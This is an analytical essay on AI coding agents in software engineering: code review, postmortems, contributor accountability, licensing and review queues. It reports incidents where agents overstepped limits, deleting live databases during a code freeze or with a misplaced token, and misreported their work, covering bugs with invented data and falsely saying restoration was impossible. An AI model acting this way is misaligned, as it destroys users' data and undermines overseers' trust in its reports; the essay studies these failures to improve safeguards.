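Xu and colleagues studied what happened after projects adopted Copilot's reviewer, which GitHub introduced in February 2025. They followed maintainers, the people who review and merge contributions, in 3,937 Python projects through February 2026, and compared 689 who began using the tool with 1,902 who did not. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10 percent more pull requests and handled about 14 percent more comments on each one. An open pull request from a person was about 4 percent more likely to be merged at any given moment if Copilot had reviewed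 it, while one from a bot was about 21 percent less likely.

The difference for bots may not apply to coding agents. Most of the bots in the study followed fixed rules, and agents accounted for only 1.7 percent of pull requests. Maintainers could also choose which changes Copilot reviewed, and a faster merge does not show that the review caught more defects. The speed advantage shrank as changes grew larger, which fits Xu and colleagues' view that people still have to judge complicated code. Copilot seems to have given maintainers more to read while leaving the final decision to them.

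A company can measure an AI reviewer's independence on its own code by collecting past defects that passed the tests, hiding the later fixes and counting how many of the defects the reviewer finds in the original changes. This gives the value of *c* in the formula above, provided that the fixes were not in the model's training data. To check whether the reviewer tends to miss the kinds of mistakes that the company's agents make, the company can run the test separately on code written by people and code written by agents. If the reviewer misses many defects in the agents' code, that would be a reason to have a person review it. A high score would justify using the AI reviewer as another check against mistakes, but the company would still need a second person to guard against a dishonest developer.

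## Blameless postmortems when an agent took part in the failure

Suppose an agent wrote the online shop's sales-tax correction and some refunds came out a cent short. After reverting the correction, the team has to work out in its postmortem how the fault got through and what to change. Most advice on postmortems is about getting people to talk openly about their own mistakes, so it is unclear how much of it applies when an agent made the mistake.

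### From the incident to the corrective actions

A postmortem records an incident's impact and causes, what staff did to limit the impact, and what they will do to prevent another incident, according to *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's book on keeping large services running. Teams decide in advance which events call for a postmortem. Google's common triggers include any loss of data, an outage beyond a set threshold, and a failure that monitoring missed.

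A postmortem starts with a timeline. *Blameless problem solving*, from the online marketplace Etsy, describes how staff build the timeline together in a meeting, then draw lessons and recommend changes. The shop's timeline might record that the team merged the agent's pull request on Monday, that every customer had the new version by Wednesday and that somebody complained on Friday. The gap between Wednesday and Friday is also a finding, because no alert compared refunds with the original charges.

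Most failures have several causes. Google's sample postmortem, whose opening Medrano Llama (2022) reproduced in a conference talk, describes an invented 66-minute outage of a Shakespeare search service. The service went down because traffic surged after the discovery of a new sonnet and a fault in the program used up resources whenever a search failed. The shop's failure might have come from an instruction that mentioned only the checkout, a missing test, and a reviewer who did not know that refunds had their own code.

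Each corrective action needs an owner and a date, so one developer might write the missing test by Thursday while another adds the alert. A resolution to be more careful is useless because nobody can check whether anyone did it. At Google, senior engineers then review the draft to check that the analysis of the cause is deep enough and the fixes are prioritized correctly. The team shares the final version as widely as useful and files it with earlier ones. New engineers sometimes reenact an old incident as training.

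### Why postmortems leave out blame

John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at Etsy, argued for blamelessness in a 2012 post that he republished on his blog, Kitchen Soap (2013). He described a cycle that starts when managers punish or shame an engineer who contributed to a failure. Other engineers then trust their managers less and stop giving detailed accounts of what they did. Managers come to know less about how people work, engineers hear less about hidden weaknesses, and further errors become more likely.

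Allspaw drew on what safety researchers call the New View of human error, which treats an error as the start of an investigation into why the action seemed sensible at the time. Sidney Dekker is its best-known advocate, and Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* recommends his books on accidents. Etsy (2016) adopted the New View in a guide for people who run postmortem meetings. Google similarly asks postmortem writers to assume that everyone meant well and acted reasonably on the information they had.

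A licensing board has to decide whether the engineer was at fault, and an engineer who could lose a livelihood has good reason to volunteer as little information as possible. Licensing and blameless postmortems can still coexist. Google traces blameless practice to health care and aviation, where doctors and pilots hold licenses, and software adopted the practice without the licensing.

The evidence that blamelessness prevents failures comes mostly from companies that practice it. Google credits its postmortem culture with fewer outages but gives no figures, and a company that invests heavily in reliability would probably have fewer outages anyway. A more persuasive argument is that staff who fear blame conceal weaknesses, which the organization then cannot fix.

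### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for entrepreneurs who sell software by subscription. In July 2025 he was building an app for it on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from descriptions in plain language. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) follows his posts. On July 12 he was delighted with a prototype built in a few hours. On July 17 he reported that he had spent $607.70 in three and a half days on top of his monthly plan, and said he didn't mind. By the next day he was complaining that the agent covered up bugs with invented data and false reports, and he then found that his database was gone.

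The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so nothing was supposed to change. When some database queries returned no results, the agent ran destructive commands on the live data. It then told him he could not restore an earlier version because it had destroyed all of the earlier versions. On July 19 he found the restore worked.

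Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on July 20 that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem, NDTV reported. The Stack blamed the customer in its headline. SaaStr accepted a little of the fault in its account, since nobody there had realized the app used a single database for both development and live data. SaaStr listed five causes, including the lack of a mode for planning without making changes and the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation.

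| Cause, according to SaaStr | What Replit changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Development work and live data shared one database | Separate databases, with the agent restricted to the development one | Older apps had to move to the new arrangement |
| The agent kept changing code during the freeze, and users had no mode for planning only | A planning-only mode, in which users can discuss work without changing anything | Users still could not enforce a freeze |
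| The agent wrongly said that restoring was impossible, and could not read the documentation on it | One-click restore, and access to the documentation | Users still have to check what the agent says about recovery |

Separating the databases was the most valuable fix because it does not depend on the agent following instructions. SaaStr says Lemkin warned the agent eleven times in capital letters during the freeze. Those warnings may instead have been about a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created, which The Register describes just before quoting him on them. Either way, repeating the instruction did not work. Replit's *Development and production databases* says the agent can now read live data through a read-only copy but cannot change it.

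That protection has limits. When a user publishes an update, Replit applies any changes in the development database's structure, including deleted columns, to the live database. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but a user who approves without reading could still lose records. The protection probably doesn't cover an app connected to an outside database. The rollout was also slow. Masad announced the changes within 72 hours, but Replit documentation updated after June 2026 still explains how to spot an older app whose development and live versions may share a database.

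### The agent's explanation and the session log

Lemkin asked the agent why it had deleted the data. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent's reasons included having "panicked instead of thinking", and that it scored the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100. No corrective action follows from either statement. Lemkin called the agent's false claim about restoring the data a lie, although he told Fortune (2025) that the agent might not have known about the recovery options. SaaStr's finding that the agent could not read the documentation supports the second explanation, and it gave Replit something to fix. Asking what information the actor had is therefore useful even when the actor does not fear punishment.

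An agent wrote a fuller explanation after a similar failure on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports founder Jer Crane's account. The agent was doing routine work in staging, a test copy of the system, when its credentials did not match. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the live database and its backups, which were stored on the same volume.

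The agent told Crane that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the live system used the same volume and had not read Railway's documentation. The session log, which records the agent's commands and their results, can show whether it opened the documentation but not whether it guessed. The model gave that reason after the deletion, in reply to an angry customer, and a made-up reason that fit the events would look the same as a true one.

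The agent's confession was also inaccurate in one respect. The agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, which Live Science quoted in its headline, *'I violated every principle I was given'*. But the rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command. A team that believed the confession would conclude that the agent had ignored a clear rule, when the rule did not cover the most dangerous thing the agent could do.

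A session log is usually better evidence of the sequence of events than anyone's memory. *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* reports that Etsy asks engineers to describe what they did, expected and assumed. People who know how an event ended tend to remember it as more predictable than it was, and the blog post *Keeping a journal to fight creeping determinism* proposes a written journal to counter this. A session log is such a journal, written by the agent's tool as the work happens. The team has to save it promptly, because it may be on one developer's computer or with the vendor.

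The log would show that the PocketOS agent used the token, but not why the token had such wide powers or why a copy of it was in that file. Only people at PocketOS and Railway could explain that, and they may have reasons to keep quiet. Crane wrote that his company had contacted lawyers, which tends to make people more guarded. Blamelessness still matters for the people who wrote the agent's instructions, granted its access and approved its work. If they fear punishment, they can blame the agent, and the inquiry will stop there, just as it does when managers blame an employee.

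Investigators can also repeat the event with an agent, which they cannot do with a person. The shop could give the same model the same task 100 times in an isolated copy of its system and count how often the refunds come out wrong. If it happens 30 times, the instructions or the code probably mislead the model in a consistent way. If it happens once, rewording the instructions is unlikely to help much, and a test that catches the error is more useful. This works only while the vendor offers the same version of the model.

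### Where the lesson is stored

An engineer who has deleted a live database will probably remember it for years, but an agent needs somebody to store the lesson in its instructions, its permissions or the tests. A lesson stored in a shared system can reach every copy of the agent the same day, while a company with 200 engineers would have to teach each one.

Railway changed how its system handles deletions in response to the incident. Its dashboard had always let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but a program that sent the same request directly got an immediate and permanent deletion. In the company's account, Abdelwahab explains that automated release scripts had relied on this behavior and that the system handled the agent's request as it would have handled a script's. Deletions by either route now take effect only after 48 hours. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and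 began work to make each token's limits clearer, according to a daily.dev summary of the post.

The delay that Railway describes is a better safeguard than a confirmation before every deletion, which is how *Αδιανόητο* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, describes the fix. An agent trying to delete a volume can type "DELETE" when a program asks for confirmation. A delay protects the data whether a person, a script or an agent sent the request, as long as somebody notices within two days.

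Crane and Railway each wrote their own account of the failure. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, notes that Crane emphasized the surrounding systems more than the model's decision. Ta Nea lists the five changes Crane proposed for the industry: stricter confirmations, tokens with narrower powers, backups stored separately, simpler recovery and better protection where agents work on live systems. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a customer's rogue AI that held a token with full permissions. On the evening of April 26, he restored the data within an hour from emergency backups that customers could not see. Until then, PocketOS had been working from a three-month-old copy and rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

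A postmortem within PocketOS would have added keeping a recent backup with another provider, an action neither account stresses. PocketOS, Railway, Cursor and Anthropic shared responsibility for the conditions behind the failure, and none could carry out all the corrective actions alone. A postmortem works best when everyone who controls a cause is in the same organization.

For the same reason, what Replit learned did not protect customers of other services. Replit began separating development from live data nine months before the PocketOS deletion. Three months after that deletion, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a developer's live environment for a test one and destroyed the database. Backups restored only part of the data.

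Companies can replace an agent's model with a newer one that may well make fewer mistakes, but they may be wrong to hope that this will solve the problem. Allspaw rejected the equivalent idea about staff, the "Bad Apple Theory". *Handling incidents, not blame* (404 Tech Support, 2015) summarizes his point that a company cannot swap people who make mistakes for a newer model that makes none. Three incidents are too few to estimate error rates, but suppose a company runs 50,000 agent sessions a year and a new model cuts destructive errors from one in 1,000 sessions to one in 10,000. If its agents kept the power to delete live data, the company would still have five destructive errors a year.

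Changing the model can also undo a lesson, because an instruction written for the old model may have less effect on the new one. The team can guard against this by keeping each past incident as a test and rerunning it after every model change.

### Responsibility without blame

Advocates of blamelessness reject the common objection that it lets everyone off. They say it asks more of the people involved, because they have to explain their mistakes in full. Chad Dickerson, Etsy's chief executive at the time, described employees who emailed the whole company about an error so that others would not repeat it. Code for America calls this forward-looking accountability. The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* insists that teams name mistakes plainly before asking what caused them, and a reader who commented on the article made an exception for malice. Google's best-known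 example is an engineer whose release took down a critical service. He rolled it back within four minutes, and his colleagues gave him two bonuses and a round of applause.

Blamelessness is hard to practice, even for people who believe in it. PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem* observes that people react to an unexpected failure in ways that distort their understanding of it. When an agent is involved, the person who instructed it is an obvious target for blame, as when Amazon called the Kiro outage user error. If developers expect to be blamed for whatever an agent does, some will stop mentioning that they used one. Their colleagues would then review the change as a person's work, and any later postmortem would start with a false timeline.

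An agent can describe its mistake but cannot take on the duty to prevent the next one, so every corrective action needs a human owner, even when an agent does the work. If the shop decides that its agent should no longer edit refund code without a test, a named developer has to change the agent's permissions and confirm that the restriction works. A postmortem does not settle customer compensation, which is a matter for contracts and courts.

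Customers usually cannot attend the postmortem meeting, so a blameless process may look to them as if nobody is answering for the failure. Publishing the postmortem gives them some way to check whether the company made the changes it promised. A Replit customer can check their own app's settings to see whether the databases are separate, and a Railway customer can delete a test volume and see whether it is still recoverable the next day.

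## Who answers for an agent's contribution

After a failure, a company can assign each corrective action to one of its employees. An open-source project can't assign them to a stranger who submits an agent's work, so it has to decide who will answer for a change before accepting it.

### Which parts of a pull request an agent can take over

In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, software engineering researchers Christoph Treude and Sebastian Baltes distinguish five roles of a pull request. Integration groups changes so that a team can test and merge them together. Review lets people inspect and discuss the changes. Rationale is the record of why someone made a change and why the project accepted or rejected it. Accountability covers who proposed a change, who approved it and who has the right to merge. External contribution lets people propose changes to code they don't have permission to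 alter.

Agents already do much of the integration and some of the review. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have a review bot named Sashiko, according to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026). Kernel developer Jakub Kicinski said in August that they run several AI models on each patch (a proposed code change) to filter out invented findings.

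An agent can also supply a rationale. With each change, Entire, a developer tools company, saves the agent's prompts, its commands and the files it touched. As the PocketOS failure showed, such a record is better evidence of what an agent did than of why. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents and found complaints in 22 that the history behind agents' code gets lost. None of the 22 included a test of whether keeping that history helps reviewers find defects.

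Accountability is the hardest role for an agent to fill because it requires more than a record of who made a change. Five of the documents propose giving each agent its own identity and a limited scope of action. A project could then trace a bad change to a particular agent and block it. But the agent would lose nothing, and its operator could open another account. A human contributor can lose their reputation or commit rights, and others can still ask them about the code two years later.

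Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, an AI assistant that finds a bug should try to reproduce it, write a fix, check that the fix works and explain it in a detailed message. It also has to list anything it could not test, because unverified reports waste maintainers' time. A person then reviews the result and sends it, and the assistant may never send anything itself.

### What maintainers want from contributors

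Treude and Baltes looked at 50 announcements, policies, essays and articles published between October 2025 and October 2026. The most common complaint, mentioned in 35 of them, was that reviewers could not keep up. But all nine documents by maintainers mentioned contribution norms, meaning unsettled expectations about how contributors should behave toward a project. Seven of the nine mentioned accountability, and none mentioned volume or infrastructure.

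Despite that last result, maintainers do care about the number of contributions. Rust's maintainers counted 1,281 open pull requests when they explained their policy. The message introducing the policy of LLVM, an open-source collection of tools for building compilers, begins by describing a rise in "nuisance contributions" during 2025 (LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*). Treude and Baltes paired volume with strain on infrastructure, which is a problem for GitHub more than for a single project. Maintainers seem to mind the number of contributions mainly because each one takes their time and many come from people who put little effort into them. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, wrote that agents had removed the "natural effort-based backpressure" that used to hold back careless submissions.

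Projects had most often responded by limiting who may submit pull requests. Twelve documents favored this, and seven of those were policies already in force. Eleven favored replacing pull requests, but only Zed, which makes a code editor, reported using a replacement, and only on one of its own projects. Treude and Baltes began their search from a single news article, and software vendors wrote 22 of the 50 documents, so these counts do not show how common each response is among projects in general.

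Hora and Robbes, whom Rahman and colleagues cite, found that 118 of the 1,000 GitHub projects with the most stars had a policy on AI contributions. Of those policies, 78 percent permitted AI assistance, 74 percent required human involvement and 51 percent required disclosure. The six projects below have stricter or more detailed rules than most.

| Project | Who may submit code | Who answers for it |
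|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Anyone | The person who signs off, who must have reviewed all AI-generated code |
| LLVM | Anyone | The contributor, who counts as the author whatever tool wrote the code |
| Rust's main repository | Anyone, but AI-generated changes need prior arrangement | The contributor, who must disclose the use of AI |
| Ghostty | People a maintainer has vouched for | The contributor, on a maintainer's word |
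| Ladybird, a web browser | Maintainers only | A maintainer |
| OpenAI's Codex agent | Nobody outside the project | The project's own staff |

LLVM's policy gives the fullest account of a contributor's responsibilities. Contributors must read everything an AI tool has written before asking anyone else to read it, and must be able to answer questions about it during review. LLVM calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing it takes more from the project than the contribution adds. A maintainer who receives one can reply with a standard message asking for further justification, and moderators can lock the conversation if nothing improves. A reviewer can test accountability by asking a question, but the test is imperfect because a contributor can paste the question into the agent and send back its answer, which LLVM's policy specifically discourages.

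LLVM also bans agents that act in its online spaces without a person's approval, including AI reviewers that post comments nobody has checked. The project's council individually approved the only exception, a bot that maintains a particular set of build files. The bot has one narrow job, like the "trusted robots" that SLSA exempts from two-person review.

Jynn Nelson (2026) explained in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* that five teams had adopted Rust's rules for the project's main repository, and that the rules were not an official position on language models. Other Rust repositories and independent packages are not automatically subject to them, according to Linuxiac's *Rust Adopts Official Policy for AI-Generated Contributions*. Contributors may still use AI tools to ask questions, analyze code and check their own work. The rules also apply to people who use a language model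 to find problems and then report them, since a false report takes up a maintainer's time just as a bad patch does.

Ghostty's vouching is a small private version of the references that an engineer needs for a license. It gives a newcomer's work a sponsor, but the sponsor need not have read the work. Ladybird goes further and refuses code from outsiders. OpenAI's Codex repository also refuses outside code, but for a different reason. OpenAI considers writing the code "comparatively straightforward with the help of Codex itself", so a stranger's patch saves its staff little.

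A project that closes to outside contributors loses little code. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Pinto and colleagues in which casual contributors were 49 percent of all contributors to popular GitHub projects but made under 2 percent of the commits, or recorded changes. A closed project may lose more later, because maintainers start out as newcomers. LLVM tries to protect newcomers' path to becoming maintainers by reserving its easiest issues for people who want to learn and forbidding anyone to solve them with AI. Even projects that stay open may be getting harder to enter. Rahman and colleagues also cite research by Afroz and colleagues on 294 projects, in which the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18 percent lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been.

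### What a sign-off certifies

Each kernel patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line with the submitter's name and email address. By adding it, the submitter certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that they have the right to contribute the code under the project's license. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the purpose of the certificate is to have a human accountable for every patch.

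The certificate covers only the right to submit the code, not whether the code works. The kernel's rules on AI also require the person who signs to review all AI-generated code and take "full responsibility for the contribution". A signer who submits bad code mostly risks their standing among other developers, because the kernel's license, version 2 of the GNU General Public License, disclaims any warranty as far as the law allows. A user whose server crashes would have little chance of recovering the cost from the signer.

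The Linux kernel's rules prohibit AI agents from adding the Signed-off-by line because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The certificate is useful because someone has made a claim and can face the consequences if it is untrue. An agent cannot own a copyright, make a binding promise or appear in court. The network software project NetworkManager applies the same rule to its own license and tells contributors that "a tool cannot certify that for you", according to It's FOSS's *AI Can No Longer Rampage Through Rust's Code Repo*.

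People who sign for an agent's code may still be certifying its origin without being able to check it. A model can reproduce code from its training data, and LLVM warns contributors that regenerating copyrighted material with AI does not remove the copyright. Developers know when they have copied a function from another program themselves, but they probably won't know when an agent has, and reading the function carefully will not reveal where it came from.

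Linux kernel developers have also tried recording which tool wrote the code. From version 7.0, released in 2026, the kernel documentation called for an "Assisted-by" line with the AI tool's name and model version. In July, Christian Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, reduced the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", for large language model, because naming products gave their makers free advertising. Another developer wanted to drop it. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior maintainer, objected in the email discussion *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* that he needed the signal to review such patches accordingly. He wrote that if contributors lied about it, "that's on them".

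By October he had changed his mind, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*. The kernel's leading maintainers agreed on October 8 to abandon the tag, and the current documentation no longer mentions it. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the version 7.3 cycle, about 10 percent, carried the tag, while one maintainer guessed that 90 percent of contributors used language models. Some contributors had never heard of the rule, and others feared a backlash. Maintainers still want to know how a patch was made, and they suggested that contributors explain this in the message accompanying a set of patches.

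The sign-off survived because maintainers can see when it is missing. They can refuse an unsigned patch, but they can't tell whether a patch without an AI tag needed one. Rust and LLVM still ask for disclosure and have the same problem. Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, argued that a project should set clear expectations even if some people ignore them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, answered that developers should understand their code whatever tools they used, and sarcastically suggested that Pinchart give up compilers. Torvalds is more convincing about labels, but a sign-off can't show that somebody understood the code either, so maintainers still have to ask.

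### Who pays when code does harm

When a patient sues a doctor for malpractice, the court compares the doctor's conduct with the profession's accepted practice, which other doctors testify about. Software developers have no comparable standard. Someone harmed by bad software usually has to sue the company that supplied it. In *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), Chinmayi Sharma writes that in the United States these companies defend themselves with liability waivers and Section 230, a law that largely protects online services from liability for what others post, and that courts often dismiss the case before the plaintiff can demand internal documents.

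The legal scholar Bryan Choi has raised the possibility of treating software engineers as professionals who can be sued for malpractice. According to Sharma's longer law review article, Choi doubts that the malpractice standard suits AI engineers, because their field is young and has not agreed on how to do the work properly. The ACM's panel opposed software licenses in 1999 for much the same reason.

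A malpractice standard would also protect developers. Suppose the developer at the online shop read the agent's sales-tax correction, ran the usual tests and still missed the fault in refunds. A court applying a professional standard would ask whether a competent developer would have done more, and the answer might be no. A project that demands "full responsibility" makes no such allowance, although its members may be forgiving in practice. In either case, the shop would still owe its customers the missing cents. Whether it could recover anything from the agent's maker would depend largely on their contract.

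### A named person for every change

Most of these projects rely on the simplest arrangement, in which one person answers for each change, however much of it an agent wrote. That person chose the task, could have rejected the result and can explain why the change is needed. The arrangement requires no new law or institution. It also gives that person a reason to read the code, and nobody else can stop a change before others spend time on it. Reviewers want this arrangement too. Rahman and colleagues' respondents did not reject AI-written changes as such, but they looked for somebody who would respond during the review and own the code after the merge.

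The main objection is that the named person may take the blame for something they could not control. Jer Crane did not know how much access the token found by the PocketOS agent gave, and Amazon called the Kiro outage user error. A developer whose manager expects 20 agent-written changes a day will sign for code they had no time to read. If one of those changes fails, the developer's name draws attention away from the manager who set the pace and the company that made the agent.

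The objection is strongest inside companies. A volunteer who cannot keep up with an agent can submit fewer patches, and LLVM advises newcomers to start with small changes they fully understand. An employee may not have that choice. A licensed engineer who is told to seal unsupervised work can cite the rule on responsible charge and refuse, and the employer has to respect that. A software company could offer similar protection by letting the named developer reject any change the agent makes, limit its permissions and take the time to read its work, because naming a developer without those powers only identifies whom to blame.

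### Licenses for AI engineers

Sharma wants the law to give engineers that power to refuse. She proposes that only licensed engineers should build commercial AI products. They would need suitable training and would have to follow technical and ethical standards that a body of AI engineers would write and update. Colleagues or members of the public could report engineers to a professional tribunal, which could punish them much as a state licensing board does. People harmed by careless work could sue for malpractice, and Sharma expects employers to pay for the insurance, as hospitals do for their doctors.

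Sharma's strongest argument is that licenses would help engineers resist pressure from employers. Companies reward engineers for building quickly, and safety work causes delay. An engineer who could lose a license for skipping a safety check has a reason to refuse when told to skip one, and an employer who insisted would risk liability. As an example of what can happen without licenses, Sharma cites the hundreds of AI tools that developers built to help hospitals with COVID-19, some within four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in how the developers had trained and tested the tools, and concluded that none was ready for use on patients, although hospitals were already using some.

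Critics reply that executives, not engineers, decide what a company builds. Sharma compares the company to a hospital, whose board sets the budget but cannot order doctors to commit malpractice. The comparison depends on a compulsory license, since a hospital cannot replace a reluctant surgeon with an unlicensed one. The failure of the voluntary software examination is weak evidence against her plan because her license would be compulsory. She answers the objection that AI has no settled standards by arguing that other professions began with crude minimum rules against the worst practices and refined them. She also points out that people now build models without a basic grasp of the statistics involved. An examination could plausibly test that knowledge, though this is a more modest aim than assuring public safety.

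The plan has a gap for agents' contributions. Sharma would let the licensing body define what counts as building AI. If the definition covered only the people who train and assemble AI systems, the developer who told an agent to fix the sales tax would need no license, and nobody new would answer for that pull request. The license would apply to the agent's maker instead. A tribunal might ask why the engineers at such a company released an agent that could delete live data during a code freeze. It would have to decide which of the many people who worked on the model had shown poor judgment. Sharma partly answers this by suggesting that professional standards could require engineers to document their decisions, as doctors keep notes on consultations.

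### Certificates for agents

A third proposal is to examine the agent itself. Misra (2024), in *Licensing AI Agents*, argued for certifying agents that do the work of doctors, lawyers and financial advisers. An agent would have to pass tests set by the profession's experts, record its decisions, hand uncertain cases to a person and be recertified periodically. Misra was an executive at the health care company McKesson, and the article is an opinion piece that reports no trial of the scheme.

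In one respect, an agent is easier to examine than a person. An engineer takes the licensing examination once or twice and faces a few dozen problems, while an examiner could run an agent through thousands of tasks, including rare emergencies, and repeat the ones it failed. The result would apply to every copy of that agent. A shop that knew an agent had failed one refund task in ten would know more about it than it usually knows about a new employee.

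But the certificate would soon be out of date. Misra's example is a medical agent that receives new research once a year, whereas the makers of all four coding agents in Yu and colleagues' study updated them during 2025 alone. An agent's behavior also depends on its instructions, tools and permissions, so a certificate for the model that PocketOS used would not have covered the misplaced token. The examination would also be unreliable if its tests were flawed, as those in the coding benchmarks were.

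Another objection, from Sharma, is that licensing products or companies strengthens the largest firms. A licensed engineer can take the license from a large company to a new one, but a small company would have to pay to certify every agent it makes.

Misra expects that licensed professionals would still supervise certified agents and answer for what they did. A doctor, for example, would review a medical agent's diagnoses and correct the wrong ones. This accountability depends on an existing license, and software has no equivalent. Certification would give an ordinary developer supervising a coding agent more information about it, but no more power to refuse its work.

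## What happens when changes arrive faster than people can review them

A named developer can answer for an agent's change only after reading it, and agents can write changes faster than anyone can read them. When changes arrive faster than a team can review them properly, some wait longer, and people read others less carefully or merge them unread. Companies' records show all three outcomes, but studies differ on which is typical.

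### Review as a queue

Suppose one developer at the online shop reviews every change to the payment code and can finish an average of six a day. If three changes arrive a day, the developer has twice the time needed. Some changes still wait, because two may arrive together or one may take the whole morning.

The simplest mathematical model of such a queue assumes that changes arrive at random moments and that review times vary at random around their average. Let λ be the number of changes that arrive in a day and μ the number the reviewer can finish in a day. On average, a new change finds L others in the queue, counting the one under review. It has to wait for all of them and then go through its own review. Each takes 1/μ of a day on average, so the change spends W = (L + 1)/μ days in the queue. (In this model, a review in progress has as much time left, on average, as one that has just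 begun.) The average number of changes in the queue also equals the daily arrivals multiplied by the time each one spends there, so L = λW. Substituting λW for L and solving for W gives:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

If a reviewer can handle an average of six changes a day and three arrive, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is a third of an eight-hour day, or 2 hours 40 minutes. At 5.7 arrivals a day, the average rises to more than three working days, although the reviewer can still keep up on average. Above six, the formula for this time no longer applies because the backlog keeps growing.

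A larger team does better if its members can stand in for one another. Suppose ten such reviewers can together finish 60 changes a day. If any of them can review any change, a formula that the Danish engineer Agner Erlang worked out for telephone exchanges gives the average times. If each change needs a particular reviewer who knows that code, the team has ten separate queues, and the simple formula applies to each.

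| Changes arriving per day | Average time if any reviewer can take any change | Average time if each change needs one particular reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 hour 21 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 48 | 1 hour 36 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 57 | 3 hours 32 minutes | 3.3 working days |
| 72 | Backlog grows by 12 a day | Backlog grows by 12 a day |

Increasing the number of changes from 48 to 57 a day, or 19 percent, more than doubles the time a change takes to get through review when the reviewers share the work, and quadruples it when they don't. At 72 changes a day, sharing no longer helps, and the backlog grows by 60 changes every working week, a full day's work for all ten reviewers.

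The *Early Adoption* study found that a single developer handled most agents' pull requests on GitHub. Maliha Noushin Raida, one of its researchers, said in Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) that this held even in small projects with more than 30 such pull requests in three months. Those projects got more changes without spreading the review among more people.

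The model also treats a reviewer's speed as fixed, but reviewers can speed up. A reviewer with 20 changes waiting can spend 40 minutes on each instead of 80, which doubles the review rate μ and clears the queue. The team would have short waits and a high merge rate, but would learn only later whether the shorter reviews had missed anything important.

Even if review quality holds steady and the same share of changes fail, more changes mean more failures, and somebody has to diagnose and repair each one. The people who do this often review code too, so repairs leave them less time for reviews that could prevent other failures.

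### A company that tripled its changes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a company that sells a customer support platform set its several hundred engineers the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company put no limit on its developers' use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

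The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labeled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-written. More people were also submitting changes, so total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many changes to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

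The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a substantive review, meaning that a human reviewer wrote at least one comment, fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Meanwhile, the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Because the total grew so much, the percentages hide part of what happened. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 at the end, which gives these approximate counts:

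| What human reviewers did | Early 2025, out of 100 | April 2026, out of 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Left no review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two thirds more changes than before, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Each person's capacity for careful review seems to have been fairly fixed, and most of the extra changes got a quick approval or no human review. Some of the silent approvals may have been thorough, since a reviewer can read a change closely and find nothing worth writing down. But it is hard to see why reviewers would find fault so much less often in the extra changes than in the earlier ones.

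Review at the company became slower as well as thinner. After the mandate, an AI-written pull request took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size that the same author opened in the same month. It also drew about 9 percent more human comments but no more rounds of revision. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, which shortened the wait by removing the human reviewer. He et al. conclude that the company kept pace by bypassing human review rather than by reviewing faster.

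These trends come from a single company with unusually generous tool budgets. Developers there started using AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare them with one another to estimate the effect on output. Their main estimate is that AI use raised an individual's output about 1.5 times by April 2026. For review, they could only describe what changed, although the tripling of the volume is an obvious cause.

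### What a stable revert rate can't show

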